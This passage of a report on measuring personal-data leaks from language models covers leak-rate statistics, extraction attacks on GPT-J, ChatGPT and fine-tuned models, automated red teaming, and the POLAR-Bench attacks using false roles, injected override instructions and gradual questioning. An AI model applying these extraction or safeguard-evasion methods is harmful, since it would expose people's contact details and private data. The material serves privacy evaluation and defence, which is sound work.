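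The refusal rate is a poor substitute for the leak rate, because an answer that isn't a refusal may contain an invented detail or no personal detail. Wrongful refusals also matter, because a chatbot could avoid every leak by refusing every request. An honest "I don't know" needs its own category, because the chatbot is neither withholding a detail nor inventing one.

Severity weighting gives more serious leaks a higher score:

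severity-weighted leak score = sum of the weights of all verified leaks / attempts

Suppose 20 of the 60 leaks are home addresses, each weighted 5, and the other 40 are personal email addresses, each weighted 2. The score is (20 × 5 + 40 × 2) / 1,000, or 0.18. A chatbot that leaked 90 email addresses and no home addresses would also score 0.18, although its leak rate would be 9% instead of 6%. The scale that Meisenbacher and colleagues used could supply the weights, but their raters' disagreement shows how open to dispute any weights would be. Evaluators should therefore publish the unweighted counts too.

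### Repeated attempts

The leak rate per person depends heavily on how many times the evaluator tries. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 2% chance per attempt becomes about 64% over 50 attempts and reaches 95% after 149.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that a single attempt can miss much of the text a model can reproduce. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the openings of 10,000 Enron emails from its training data. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the next 50 tokens for 1.3% of the emails. With random sampling and enough attempts, it did so for up to 9.04%. An attacker can often check a phone number by other means, so one success among many failures may be enough. Hayes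 and colleagues recommend measuring the extraction of personally identifiable information separately from the extraction of ordinary text.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model's answers are not always independent. If the settings remove all randomness, 50 identical requests may produce the same answer. In a continuing conversation, or with memory switched on, an early refusal can make later refusals more likely. An attacker who learns from each reply may be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, while one whose account the provider blocks will be less likely to.

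The formula also fails if the evaluator uses an average leak rate for people whose risks differ. In the invented test, the average was 6% per attempt, so the formula predicts that 46% of people would have details leaked within 10 attempts. The actual figure was 20%, because the leaks were concentrated among people whose details were easier to obtain.

Researchers have proposed rules of thumb for how many times to run each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran harmful prompts 20 times each on Llama 3.1 8B. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Neither rule suits rare leaks. If a chatbot refuses 19 times and then gives out someone's phone number,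 the majority result is still a refusal. If a leak occurs 2% of the time, 50 attempts have a 36% chance of missing it.

### Uncertainty and small counts

If an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be about 1%. A chatbot that leaks in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of producing no leaks in 300 attempts. In general, after *n* independent attempts without a leak, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

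The usual formula for a margin of error is misleading when a test finds no leaks. For an observed rate *r*, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which is zero when *r* is zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small samples, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 1.3% for no leaks in 300 attempts. The upper limit is slightly above 1% because a standard 95% interval allows for error in both directions. No interval based on such a result can rule out a rate of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even an exact method gives a lower limit of zero when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

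Ten attempts to get one person's details provide less information than one attempt for each of ten people, because some people's details are easier to obtain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for this kind of grouping can more than triple the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty. In the invented test, the usual margin around the 6% leak rate is 1.5 percentage points. If each of the 20 affected people had three leaks, allowing for the grouping would widen it to 2.4 points. In the extreme case where the chatbot either always or never reveals a given person's details, 300 attempts on 30 people amount to only 30 independent tests. Finding no leaks would then still be consistent with the chatbot revealing the details of nearly 10% of people.

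### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately.

One published comparison fails the first condition. In it, an attack called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% on harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older attack, GCG. But the newer attack's result was picked from 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 requests 50 times each on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, with no special attack, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study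 had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make them look different if it makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It misses more successes on one system, giving a measured rate of 46%, and raises more false alarms on the other, giving 60%. An attack can also benefit from the judge's errors. A Coin Flip for Safety examined Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of a request, giving the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

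The requests may also be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from an earlier study and found that only one clearly broke the provider's rules. A privacy test would have the same flaw if it counted a mayor's office number as a leak.

For privacy tests, these conditions mean that an evaluator should compare two rates only if both tests:

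- cover the same people, or random samples from the same population
- seek the same kinds of detail and give the attacker the same starting information
- match on search, memory and other features, unless the comparison is about those features
- allow the same number of attempts and combine them in the same way
- apply the same rule to partial, outdated and invented details
- use a judge whose errors the evaluator has measured on each system.

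Even then, the difference may be due to chance. If one chatbot leaks details of 20 out of 100 people and another leaks details of 14 out of a different 100, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 percentage points, so the evaluator can't tell which chatbot is safer. Testing both chatbots on the same people would usually give a more precise answer, because it removes the differences between the two groups.

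## Experiments on models whose training data are known

An evaluator who can search a model's training text can check whether a phone number was in it, how often it occurred and what came before it. They can then separate memorised details from invented ones, run true-prefix attacks and choose controls that were not in the training data. This is possible with few models, because most developers keep their training data private even when they publish the weights. Searching published data can also take a lot of computation. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index the training data of OLMo 3 32B.

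Many researchers use GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. Its training data, a public collection called the Pile, include the Enron emails. GPT-J-6B is a base model with no post-training, so tests on it measure what the weights can reproduce without safeguards.

### Prompts aimed at one person

Suppose Ingrid Vasko's emails were in the training data. An evaluator could try to extract her contact details by prompting the model with a true prefix from one of the emails, or with a question template, a fixed sentence with a gap for her name. The evaluator could also put examples of other people's names and contact details before the question so that the model continues the pattern.

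Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024), in *PII-Scope*, compared prompts that target a particular person's email address. They started from an existing list of 3,333 people from the Enron emails. The list had only 404 different email domains, and 30 of these covered almost 45% of the people, so a worked example could easily give away the domain of the target's address. They therefore kept only one person per domain. They also removed unclear names and set aside 64 people whose details the attacker was assumed to know, which left 308 people to test.

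In an earlier study, *PII-Compass*, the same team (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tried to recover the phone numbers of 1,952 people in the Enron emails. They introduced a hybrid prompt, which puts the text that preceded one person's number in front of a question about somebody else. Both studies used GPT-J-6B. The table gives the best result for each kind of prompt, with one attempt per person.

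| What the prompt contained | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| True prefix | 21.5% | About 6% |
| Question template | 3.9% | 0.15% |
| Worked examples and template | 8.1% | 0.36% |
| Another person's prefix and template | 8.8% | 0.92% |

The email result for true prefixes used 150 tokens of context, although the recovery rate had almost levelled off by 100. True prefixes recovered about 40 times as many phone numbers as the best template, which found only three people's numbers. The gap was much smaller for email addresses, perhaps because a person's name often reveals part of the address.

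A former partner who knows Ingrid's name but has never seen her emails would have to use a template. A true-prefix test greatly overstates this attacker's chance of success on one attempt. Better wording doesn't help much. When Nakka and colleagues had GPT-4 write 128 different templates, the best recovered 0.2% of the phone numbers, one more person's number than before. All 128 together recovered 0.92%.

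An attacker with a few real emails from the same organisation is more dangerous. Trying 128 prefixes from other people's emails with one template recovered 3.9% of the phone numbers. In the email study, Nakka and colleagues found that invented emails in the style of an energy company worked much less well than real ones. Results also depended heavily on the choice of prefix or worked examples, and some prefixes did worse than the template alone. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which ones to choose.

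#### Persistence and false candidates

More attempts can make up for a lack of inside knowledge. With 256 attempts per person, templates recovered 14.0% of the email addresses, and with 768 attempts, the hybrid prompts recovered 28.9%. The hybrid result is higher than that of a single true prefix, so the true-prefix attack, which Nakka and colleagues treat as an upper bound, is one only when the number of attempts is equal. With 256 attempts, true prefixes recovered 39.0%, or 33.6% according to another table in the paper.

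A person counts towards these rates if the right address appears at least once among the answers. The attacker still has to pick it out, perhaps by sending an email to each candidate. In another experiment, the researchers assumed that the attacker could do this, and used each confirmed address to improve the next round of prompts. Average recovery rose from 4–7% in the first round to 8–10.5% in the tenth, depending on the template.

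The highest success rate for phone numbers was 6.86%, after about 2,300 attempts per person. Nakka and colleagues conclude that one person in 15 has an "easily extractable" number. That seems too strong, because the attacker could also get hundreds of wrong numbers for each person. Some of the correct numbers could also be lucky guesses. If seven digits were unknown and random, 2,300 different guesses would include the right number only 0.02% of the time, but this would rise to 23% if the model could infer everything except a four-digit extension. Everyone in the test was in the training data, so there were no controls to show how often lucky guesses occurred.

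### Prompts that name nobody

Makhlouf and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B with one style of prompt, 813 ready-made sentences that stop where a contact detail would come next. They found that only 27 of the email addresses and 15 of the phone numbers the model wrote per run were real. An earlier study reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers for the same model and sentences, but didn't separate real details from invented ones.

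The sentences were the least productive prompts in the study. Blank email headers extracted 172 real addresses and 58 real phone numbers from the same model. The headers probably worked better because they resemble the start of an Enron email. Judging the model by the 27 addresses alone would understate what a simple attack can recover.

Larger models leaked more real email addresses. The Pythia models share the same training data and design but differ in size. With blank headers, the 160-million-weight model produced 6 real addresses per run, and the 1.4-billion-weight model produced 263. The share of email-like strings that were real also rose with model size, from 0.3% in the smallest Pythia model to 4.1% in the 1.4-billion-weight model and 7.5% in GPT-J-6B.

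Some of these addresses may be guesses, so the phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation. Across all runs and models, the researchers recovered about 1.5% of the numbers that occurred up to five times in the training data and 26% of those that occurred at least 46 times. Lucky guesses could account for much of the 1.5%, but they should not be so much more common for numbers that are repeated more often.

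### Controlling for cues

Luo and colleagues argue that many apparent leaks are guesses based on cues in the prompt. They measure the cue as the share of the detail that the prompt already contains in one unbroken run:

cue score = length of the longest shared run of characters / length of the detail

The calculation ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it leaves out endings such as ".com", scores the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

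If a prompt contains only the words "Ingrid Vasko" and the address is ingrid.vasko@example.com, the part before the @ sign scores 1 because all 11 of its letters appear in the prompt. The seven-letter domain shares only one letter with the prompt, so it scores 1/7. The weighted average is (11 × 1 + 7 × 1/7) / 18, or 0.67. If the prompt also mentions the clinic's website at example.com, the score is 1. A ten-digit phone number scores 0.8 if the prompt contains a fax number that differs only in the last two digits.

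The researchers then calculate a hit rate for details with weak cues:

HR(τ) = correct completions with a cue score below τ / all details with a cue score below τ

When the threshold τ is low, the hit rate should stay well above zero if the model has memorised many details, but fall close to zero if it mostly copies and completes patterns.

#### Results in 32 languages

The test used nearly 49,000 records from mC4, a public collection of web text. Each record contained a name, an email address and a phone number. The models were from the mGPT family, had between 560 million and 13 billion parameters, and were all trained on mC4.

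Given true prefixes of 100 tokens, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only details with cue scores below 0.5, the hit rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by one or two digits. Half of them were French, because the French data contained many near-duplicate numbers.

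Question templates recovered even less. The largest model supplied the right email address in 0.06% of attempts. About 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, usually with the person's name before the @ sign. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, templates worked only when the name was written in Latin letters. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and the digits of each also appeared in an email address in the prompt.

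A high cue score doesn't prove that an answer was a guess, so the researchers also tested 16,826 records from outside the training data. At each cue level, the model completed unseen details about as often as those from its training data. This is more persuasive than the cue scores alone, because the two rates should have differed if training had made these details much easier to produce. The matched comparison behind the conformal test uses the same logic.

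Membership inference also revealed little. The researchers tested eight methods on passages containing email addresses in 25 languages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the methods identified between 1.3% and 1.7% of the training passages on average, while random guessing would identify 1%.

#### How far the conclusion reaches

Luo and colleagues conclude that leaks of personal details are rare and hard to exploit once cues are controlled. Their evidence is strong for the mGPT models, but these are small by current standards, and the largest covers 61 languages. Such a model may memorise less about any one person than a larger model trained on fewer languages. The data may also matter, because the Enron emails repeat the same signatures many times.

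The researchers also tested GPT-J-6B on Enron emails and again found stronger cues for the addresses it completed. Cue strength averaged 0.77 for those addresses and 0.55 for the ones it missed, a smaller gap than in the earlier test, and there were no unseen addresses for comparison. The model recovered 0.95% of the addresses, compared with the 21.5% that Nakka and colleagues obtained from the same model with true prefixes. The two studies chose different people from the emails, so the recovery rate depends on who is included as well as on the model.

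Excluding details with strong cues can also remove real leaks. Ingrid's name alone gives her address a cue score of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the address even if the model had memorised it. Many people have addresses like this. The threshold removes cases where memorisation and guessing are hard to tell apart, but that doesn't mean they were all guesses.

A few correct answers had weak cues. The largest model completed one English phone number with a cue score of 0.20, which for a ten-digit number means that the prompt and the number shared no run longer than two digits. The model is unlikely to have guessed the number. One such case can be serious for the person affected, although it hardly changes an average over thousands of records.

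The results for generic requests are harder to interpret. When asked to list phone numbers, the largest model produced 2,074 that were in the training data, about 0.28% of the numbers it wrote. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible. Many of the matches may be coincidences, since the model wrote hundreds of thousands of numbers and the training data contain many real ones. The rate was also similar, at 0.23%, in a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, whereas memorisation usually increases with size. But the researchers did not measure how many matches random numbers would produce, so they can't rule out that some were memorised. A number listed without its owner's name is also less useful to someone looking for a particular person.

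### Fine-tuned models

Companies and hospitals often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own documents. Fine-tuning can make leaks much more likely. Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails in two passes. The best question template then recovered 26.6% of the email addresses in one attempt, up from 3.9%. With 256 attempts, the rate was 58.1%, up from 14.0%.

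The model in that experiment learned to write the emails themselves, but often a model only reads personal details while learning to produce something else, such as a label for a document. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model still memorises the details in such cases, in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents and on two sets of German hospital records. The model learned tasks such as sorting the documents or writing follow-up plans, and the answers it was trained to give did not contain the names.

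The researchers ran the same true-prefix attack on the model before and after fine-tuning, using the original model as a control. On the financial documents, the original model completed 10.0% of the personal names and the fine-tuned one completed 11.3%. Most of the apparent extraction therefore did not result from fine-tuning.

The hospital results show that a broad matching rule can mislead. For 26,306 discharge summaries, the researchers also counted any name the model produced that appeared anywhere in the records, even if it belonged to a patient other than the one in the prompt. The original model had never seen these private records, but it produced such names 1,940 times, including 719 different ones. After fine-tuning, the count ranged from 376 to 2,925 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and three of the runs fell below the original model's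 count. People often share names, so many of these matches probably reveal nothing about a patient.

By a stricter count, which included only names that correctly completed their own prefix, the model completed one name before fine-tuning and between zero and two afterwards. Adding the first letter of the name to the prompt raised the count to 25 before fine-tuning and an average of 46 afterwards, but many of these were repeats, and the number of different names remained about 15. These results are therefore weak evidence that this model memorised names from the discharge summaries, although the larger models tested did sometimes complete more names after fine-tuning.

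Szep and colleagues also found that repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced a name. This differs from the Enron results, where the most repeated details were by far the easiest to recover. Names in the headers of the discharge summaries were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. The researchers suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. The measurements also differ, because a model can often produce a common name without having memorised it, but rarely a phone number.

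The researchers tried several ways to reduce leaks, and the best one depended on the model. Differential privacy gave the strongest protection for the smallest model, but not for larger ones. One reason is that its guarantee covers individual records, while a patient's name may appear in several. Training a model with eight billion weights to prefer text with the names masked worked much better. With the first letter in the prompt, this training reduced the broad count of names from 7,564 to 43.

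### Reproducing training text without an attack

An attack shows what a model can reproduce, but not how often it reproduces training data for people who aren't trying to extract it. Barmina and colleagues call that frequency the model's propensity. They tested three base models: OLMo 3 32B, an English model called Comma, and a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. They removed any everyday or topical prompt that appeared in the training data, so that these prompts couldn't act as true prefixes. They then searched the full training data for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the models' output, because matches that long rarely occur by chance.

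| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence on a topic close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |

They summarise the comparison with a propensity score:

propensity score = *f*ₚ / (*f*ₚ + *f*꜀)

Here *f*ₚ is the rate without an attack and *f*꜀ is the rate with one. A score of 0.5 means the rates are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, so the model reproduced far more training text without an attack than with one. The score doesn't measure the absolute amount, so the researchers also report both rates.

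Most of the matching text that the models produced without a prompt was harmless. In a sample of 100 matching outputs from OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises, and licences and page templates were common among Comma's matches. The study did not look for personal data, and a phone number is too short to count as a match. Its rates therefore don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive somebody's contact details.

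Under attack, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs correctly continued the document in the prompt, so most of the long matches came from other documents. A privacy test that gives a model the start of Ingrid's email and searches the answer only for her number could therefore miss someone else's number.

### From open models to chat products

A commercial chatbot could leak either more or less than these models. If it is much larger, it may memorise more, as the larger Pythia models did. But its developer may have removed duplicates and masked personal details before training, which should reduce memorisation. The Enron emails are also unusually easy to extract personal details from, because they contain many real contact details and a lot of repetition. Outsiders usually don't know a commercial model's size or how thoroughly its developer cleaned the data, so they can't adjust the open-model results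 to predict its leak rate.

Post-training and filters add further uncertainty. A base model will simply continue an email signature, whereas a chatbot may treat it as a request for private information and refuse. Researchers have nevertheless extracted training text from ChatGPT despite such safeguards. Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce training text, and advise against applying their results to chat models without new tests.

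The main advantage of open models is that evaluators can search their training data. An evaluator who gets a phone number from a commercial chatbot can ask the number's owner whether it is correct, but can't search the training data to find out whether the model saw it.

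## Adversarial tests of deployed chat models

An evaluator who can't search a chatbot's training data can still test it for leaks in two ways. One is to try to extract personal details from training, then check whether they are real. The other is to plant a made-up detail, for example in a document the chatbot has to work with, and check whether an attacker can extract it. Planted details are much easier to score because the evaluator already knows the right answer, but they test whether a model withholds something it has just read rather than whether it repeats something it memorised.

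### Automated questions about contact details

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. At first, people wrote the test questions for chatbots by hand, which limited how many they could ask. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the work and applied it to contact details. Their method has three steps:

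1. A "red" language model writes test questions.
2. The chatbot under test answers them.
3. A classifier picks out the harmful answers. For contact details, this was a pattern-matching program.

The chatbot was a research system from the AI company DeepMind, built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. The red model wrote 100,000 different questions for each of four types of detail. The questions didn't target particular people, and some asked the chatbot for its own number. Because the researchers worked at DeepMind, they could look up each detail in Gopher's training data.

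| Type of detail | Answers containing one | Different details | Found in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| US Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| Home address | 1 | 1 | Not given; appeared to be made up |

More than four-fifths of the phone numbers were not in the training data, so the chatbot had probably invented them. Many of the others were harmless, including about 200 helplines. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 looked like fakes used as examples. But 72 phone numbers occurred exactly once in the training data, and some of these were real mobile numbers. Chance is unlikely to explain all 72 matches, because if the training data contained ten million different phone numbers, 2,790 random ten-digit numbers would match only about three of them.

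The chatbot almost always gave the rarer phone numbers in the wrong context, for example as its own number. These answers misattribute the number rather than leak it, since they don't connect it with its owner. Perez and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was unlikely to give out valid home addresses. Their evidence is limited, because pattern matching can miss some of the many address formats, and an attacker who already knows a name would ask a different question.

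Automated attackers can also become repetitive. In a separate test, the researchers trained the red model to provoke offensive replies. Its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word. A privacy attacker trained this way could find one weakness and miss others. The researchers also had the red model hold conversations of up to 16 turns, and offensive replies tended to become more common in later turns. They did not run the contact-detail test over multiple turns.

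### Extracting training data from ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues became the first outsiders to measure this kind of leakage from a major commercial chatbot on a large scale. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Their initial attack, which had worked on open models, failed almost completely. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens the model produced belonged to long passages copied from known web text. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a less conversational variant.

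The researchers then found a repetition attack that made the model drop its chat style and produce text resembling a web page. Some of that text came word for word from training data. The attack produced memorised text about 150 times as often as the earlier one, and queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The best variants of the attack recovered over 100 times as much as the worst, so an evaluator who had tried only one of the worst would have concluded that the model was safe.

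Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 of the model's outputs for personally identifiable information (PII). They used pattern matching to find phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and a language model to find irregularly formatted details, names, birthdays and social media accounts. They then looked up each detail in a large collection of web text to check whether it was real. By this test, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorised PII, as did 85.8% of those that appeared to contain PII.

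The two percentages have different denominators. Together they imply that about 20% of all outputs appeared to contain PII, and that most of these contained some PII that the researchers could find online. The verified share is much higher than for GPT-Neo-1.3B, where Makhlouf and colleagues could verify fewer than 2% of the email addresses. One likely reason is that the repetition attack made ChatGPT copy existing pages, while GPT-Neo had to complete new sentences.

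The lookup could also match a name in a sentence the model had made up, because a common name will almost certainly appear somewhere in several terabytes of web text. Finding a phone number online doesn't show that it is current or that the model attached it to the right person. The model sometimes merged two memorised texts, which could put one person's number under another's name. The 16.9% rate amounts to about 2,500 of the 15,000 outputs, but the paper describes the personal data as belonging to dozens of individuals, so the percentage measures how often the attack produced some kind of personal data, not how many people it exposed. An attacker also couldn't use this method to look for a specific person, such as Ingrid Vasko.

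#### Checking outputs against the web

OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute from four public collections of training text, nine terabytes in all. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this text. They chose this length after checking news articles newer than the collections. Apart from quotations, the articles shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with the collections, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

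This check misses any training text that the substitute lacks. To estimate how much it misses, the researchers searched Google by hand for each 50-token stretch in 494 outputs. They found 150 of the outputs online, while the automatic check had matched only 70. The amount of memorised text could therefore be about twice what the automatic check suggests.

The comparison isn't exact. The manual search accepted near matches, which raises its count, and a page on the web today was not necessarily in the training data. But Google doesn't index everything a developer might train on, such as licensed or private documents. A web search is especially likely to miss the private contact details that matter most, because a number Ingrid has never published won't appear in the results. An evaluator who treats every unmatched number as invented will miss such leaks.

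#### Why ordinary prompts missed memorised text

The extraction also gave the researchers a list of passages that a commercial model had certainly memorised, which outsiders rarely have. They took the 1,000 longest and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%. This standard true-prefix attack therefore missed over 90% of these passages, even though the same model had already reproduced them.

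The sibling model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75% of the same passages. Both models had evidently memorised much of the same text, but post-training had probably taught the chat model to reply to the start of a passage instead of continuing it.

The 75% shows that an outsider who tests only the chat version can badly underestimate memorisation. It is not an estimate of how much training data the sibling model had memorised, because the researchers chose passages they had already extracted. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a chat model is hard to audit without access to its base model. A developer has that access and could run the true-prefix attack before post-training.

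The repetition attack did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried. They discovered it in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Their percentages come from one attack on one model in 2023 and do not measure how often chatbots leak personal data today.

### Extraction since then

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four newer commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). All four reproduced some memorised copyrighted text. Gemini and Grok did so on request, while the researchers had to get round safeguards in the other two. The amounts ranged from part of a chapter to nearly a whole book, and most attempts recovered little. A best-selling novel may appear in the training data many times, while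 a private phone number may appear only once, so the results don't show how readily these models would give out the number.

Work on open models supports the same conclusion. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) extracted training text even from models with post-training, although they first had to train those models further to weaken their safeguards. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) instead studies bots that developers train on dialogues for particular tasks.

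In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would complete personal details from translated text. They collected English web passages that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and translated them into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The models could still complete some of the details, although the translations were probably not in their training data. They completed far fewer when the researchers reworded the passages, even in English. Some of the email addresses may have been guesses based on names, which stay the same in translation, but guessing alone wouldn't easily explain the drop after rewording.

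A safeguard that works in one language may not work in another, so testing a chatbot only in English can miss failures. But Nazare and colleagues tested models with at most seven billion weights, and none was a commercial chat product. None of these later studies measures how much personal data an attacker can extract from the training data of a current chatbot. The 2023 test of ChatGPT did measure this, but for a model that is now several generations old.

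### Planted details under graded attacks

Evaluators can use planted details to test current models without exposing anyone. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *POLAR-Bench* to find out which rules and attacks cause a model to fail. In each of its 7,852 tests, one model acts as a user's assistant and receives a task, a privacy policy and a document full of made-up personal details. For example, it might have to book a medical appointment without revealing the patient's insurance number. Another model plays the clinic and tries to obtain both the details it needs and the ones it shouldn't have.

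The policies come in five types:

- a list of the exact fields to withhold, such as phone number and address
- a category to withhold, such as all contact information
- a condition, such as sharing medication only with a clinician
- a limit on precision, such as giving the country but not the city
- a conflict, in which the task seems to call for a detail that the policy forbids.

The attacks also come in five types:

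- a single direct request for everything
- yes/no or multiple-choice questions that narrow down the answer
- a false role, such as an auditor or recruiter
- injected instructions that claim the authority to override the policy
- gradual questioning over three to six turns.

Combining them gives 25 settings, which the researchers spread across ten fields, including medicine, finance and recruitment. They report the share of protected details that the assistant withheld and the share of necessary details that it supplied.

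| Model | Protected details withheld | Necessary details supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3% | 74.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 57.8% | 82.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.3% | 78.1% |

The leading models of the time withheld over 99% of the protected details. GLM-5.1 had the highest average across the two measures, at 94.6, followed by GPT-5.4 at 92.6. Small models that people can run on their own computers generally did worse, even though many people choose them for privacy. Larger models did not always do better, though. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus withheld 65.7%, more than the 70-billion-parameter version.

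The type of attack mattered far more than the type of policy. Yes/no questions produced the lowest average privacy score, and gradual questioning also caused many leaks while the conversation still looked productive. Models resisted direct requests more easily, so a test that uses only direct requests will make a model look safer than it is.

Since every detail has a known value, the researchers could score the conversations by searching for matching text, without a judge model. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but the scoring can be wrong. If the attacker asks whether a patient has diabetes, the answer "yes" reveals the diagnosis without repeating it, so the search may miss the leak. If the assistant declines to confirm "whether she has diabetes", it repeats the word, and the search may count the refusal as a leak. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring misses paraphrased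 disclosures.

Results can also depend on the attacker. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker in the main test, then tried two other attackers on two of the assistants. Llama 3.3's own privacy score as an assistant hardly changed, but Apertus 70B's ranged from 57.3% to 61.2%. The tests were in English, and none of the attackers was a person with a strong motive and plenty of time.

### Leaks in written reasoning

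Many models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. A personal detail can appear in these steps even if the answer leaves it out, so an evaluator who reads only the answer may miss it. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, tested six models with 11 types of made-up detail, from names and job titles to credit card numbers. They put a detail in the prompt, with a policy against repeating it, and then asked for it either plainly or with a request for step-by-step reasoning. They ran 100 tests for each model and type of detail. The table shows how often the detail reappeared in the reasoning or the answer.

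| Model | All details, plain request | All details, with reasoning | Social Security number, plain request | Social Security number, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% | 3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 97% |

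On average, leakage rose from 52.3% to 86.3%. The models protected the most sensitive details better, but with reasoning they still repeated 55.0% of the credit card and Social Security numbers, compared with 98.3% of the least sensitive details, such as names.

Reasoning may not have caused the whole increase. The request for step-by-step reasoning also told the model to fill in a fixed form with a field for the final answer, which adds pressure to supply one. Using the same form in both conditions would have made the comparison fairer. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how many tokens the models could use for reasoning. Leakage from o3 rose from almost nothing to 53% as the limit increased, although its shorter responses often broke off before reaching an answer. For most of the other models, leakage jumped as soon as they could reason at all and then levelled off.

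Some of these answers may also not count as leaks, because in the test the same user supplies the detail and asks for it back. The model breaks a rule but doesn't reveal anything to a stranger. Harm would come if someone else could read the reasoning, for example in a company's logs. The rates therefore can't be compared with those from *POLAR-Bench*, where the assistant talks to an outsider.

Ahrend and colleagues also tested filters that check a model's text before anyone sees it. The best filter depended on the model. A filter that used Claude Opus as a judge scored above 0.99 out of 1 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek-R1, so a filter that works on one model may not work on another.

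### Why planted-detail scores say little about memorisation

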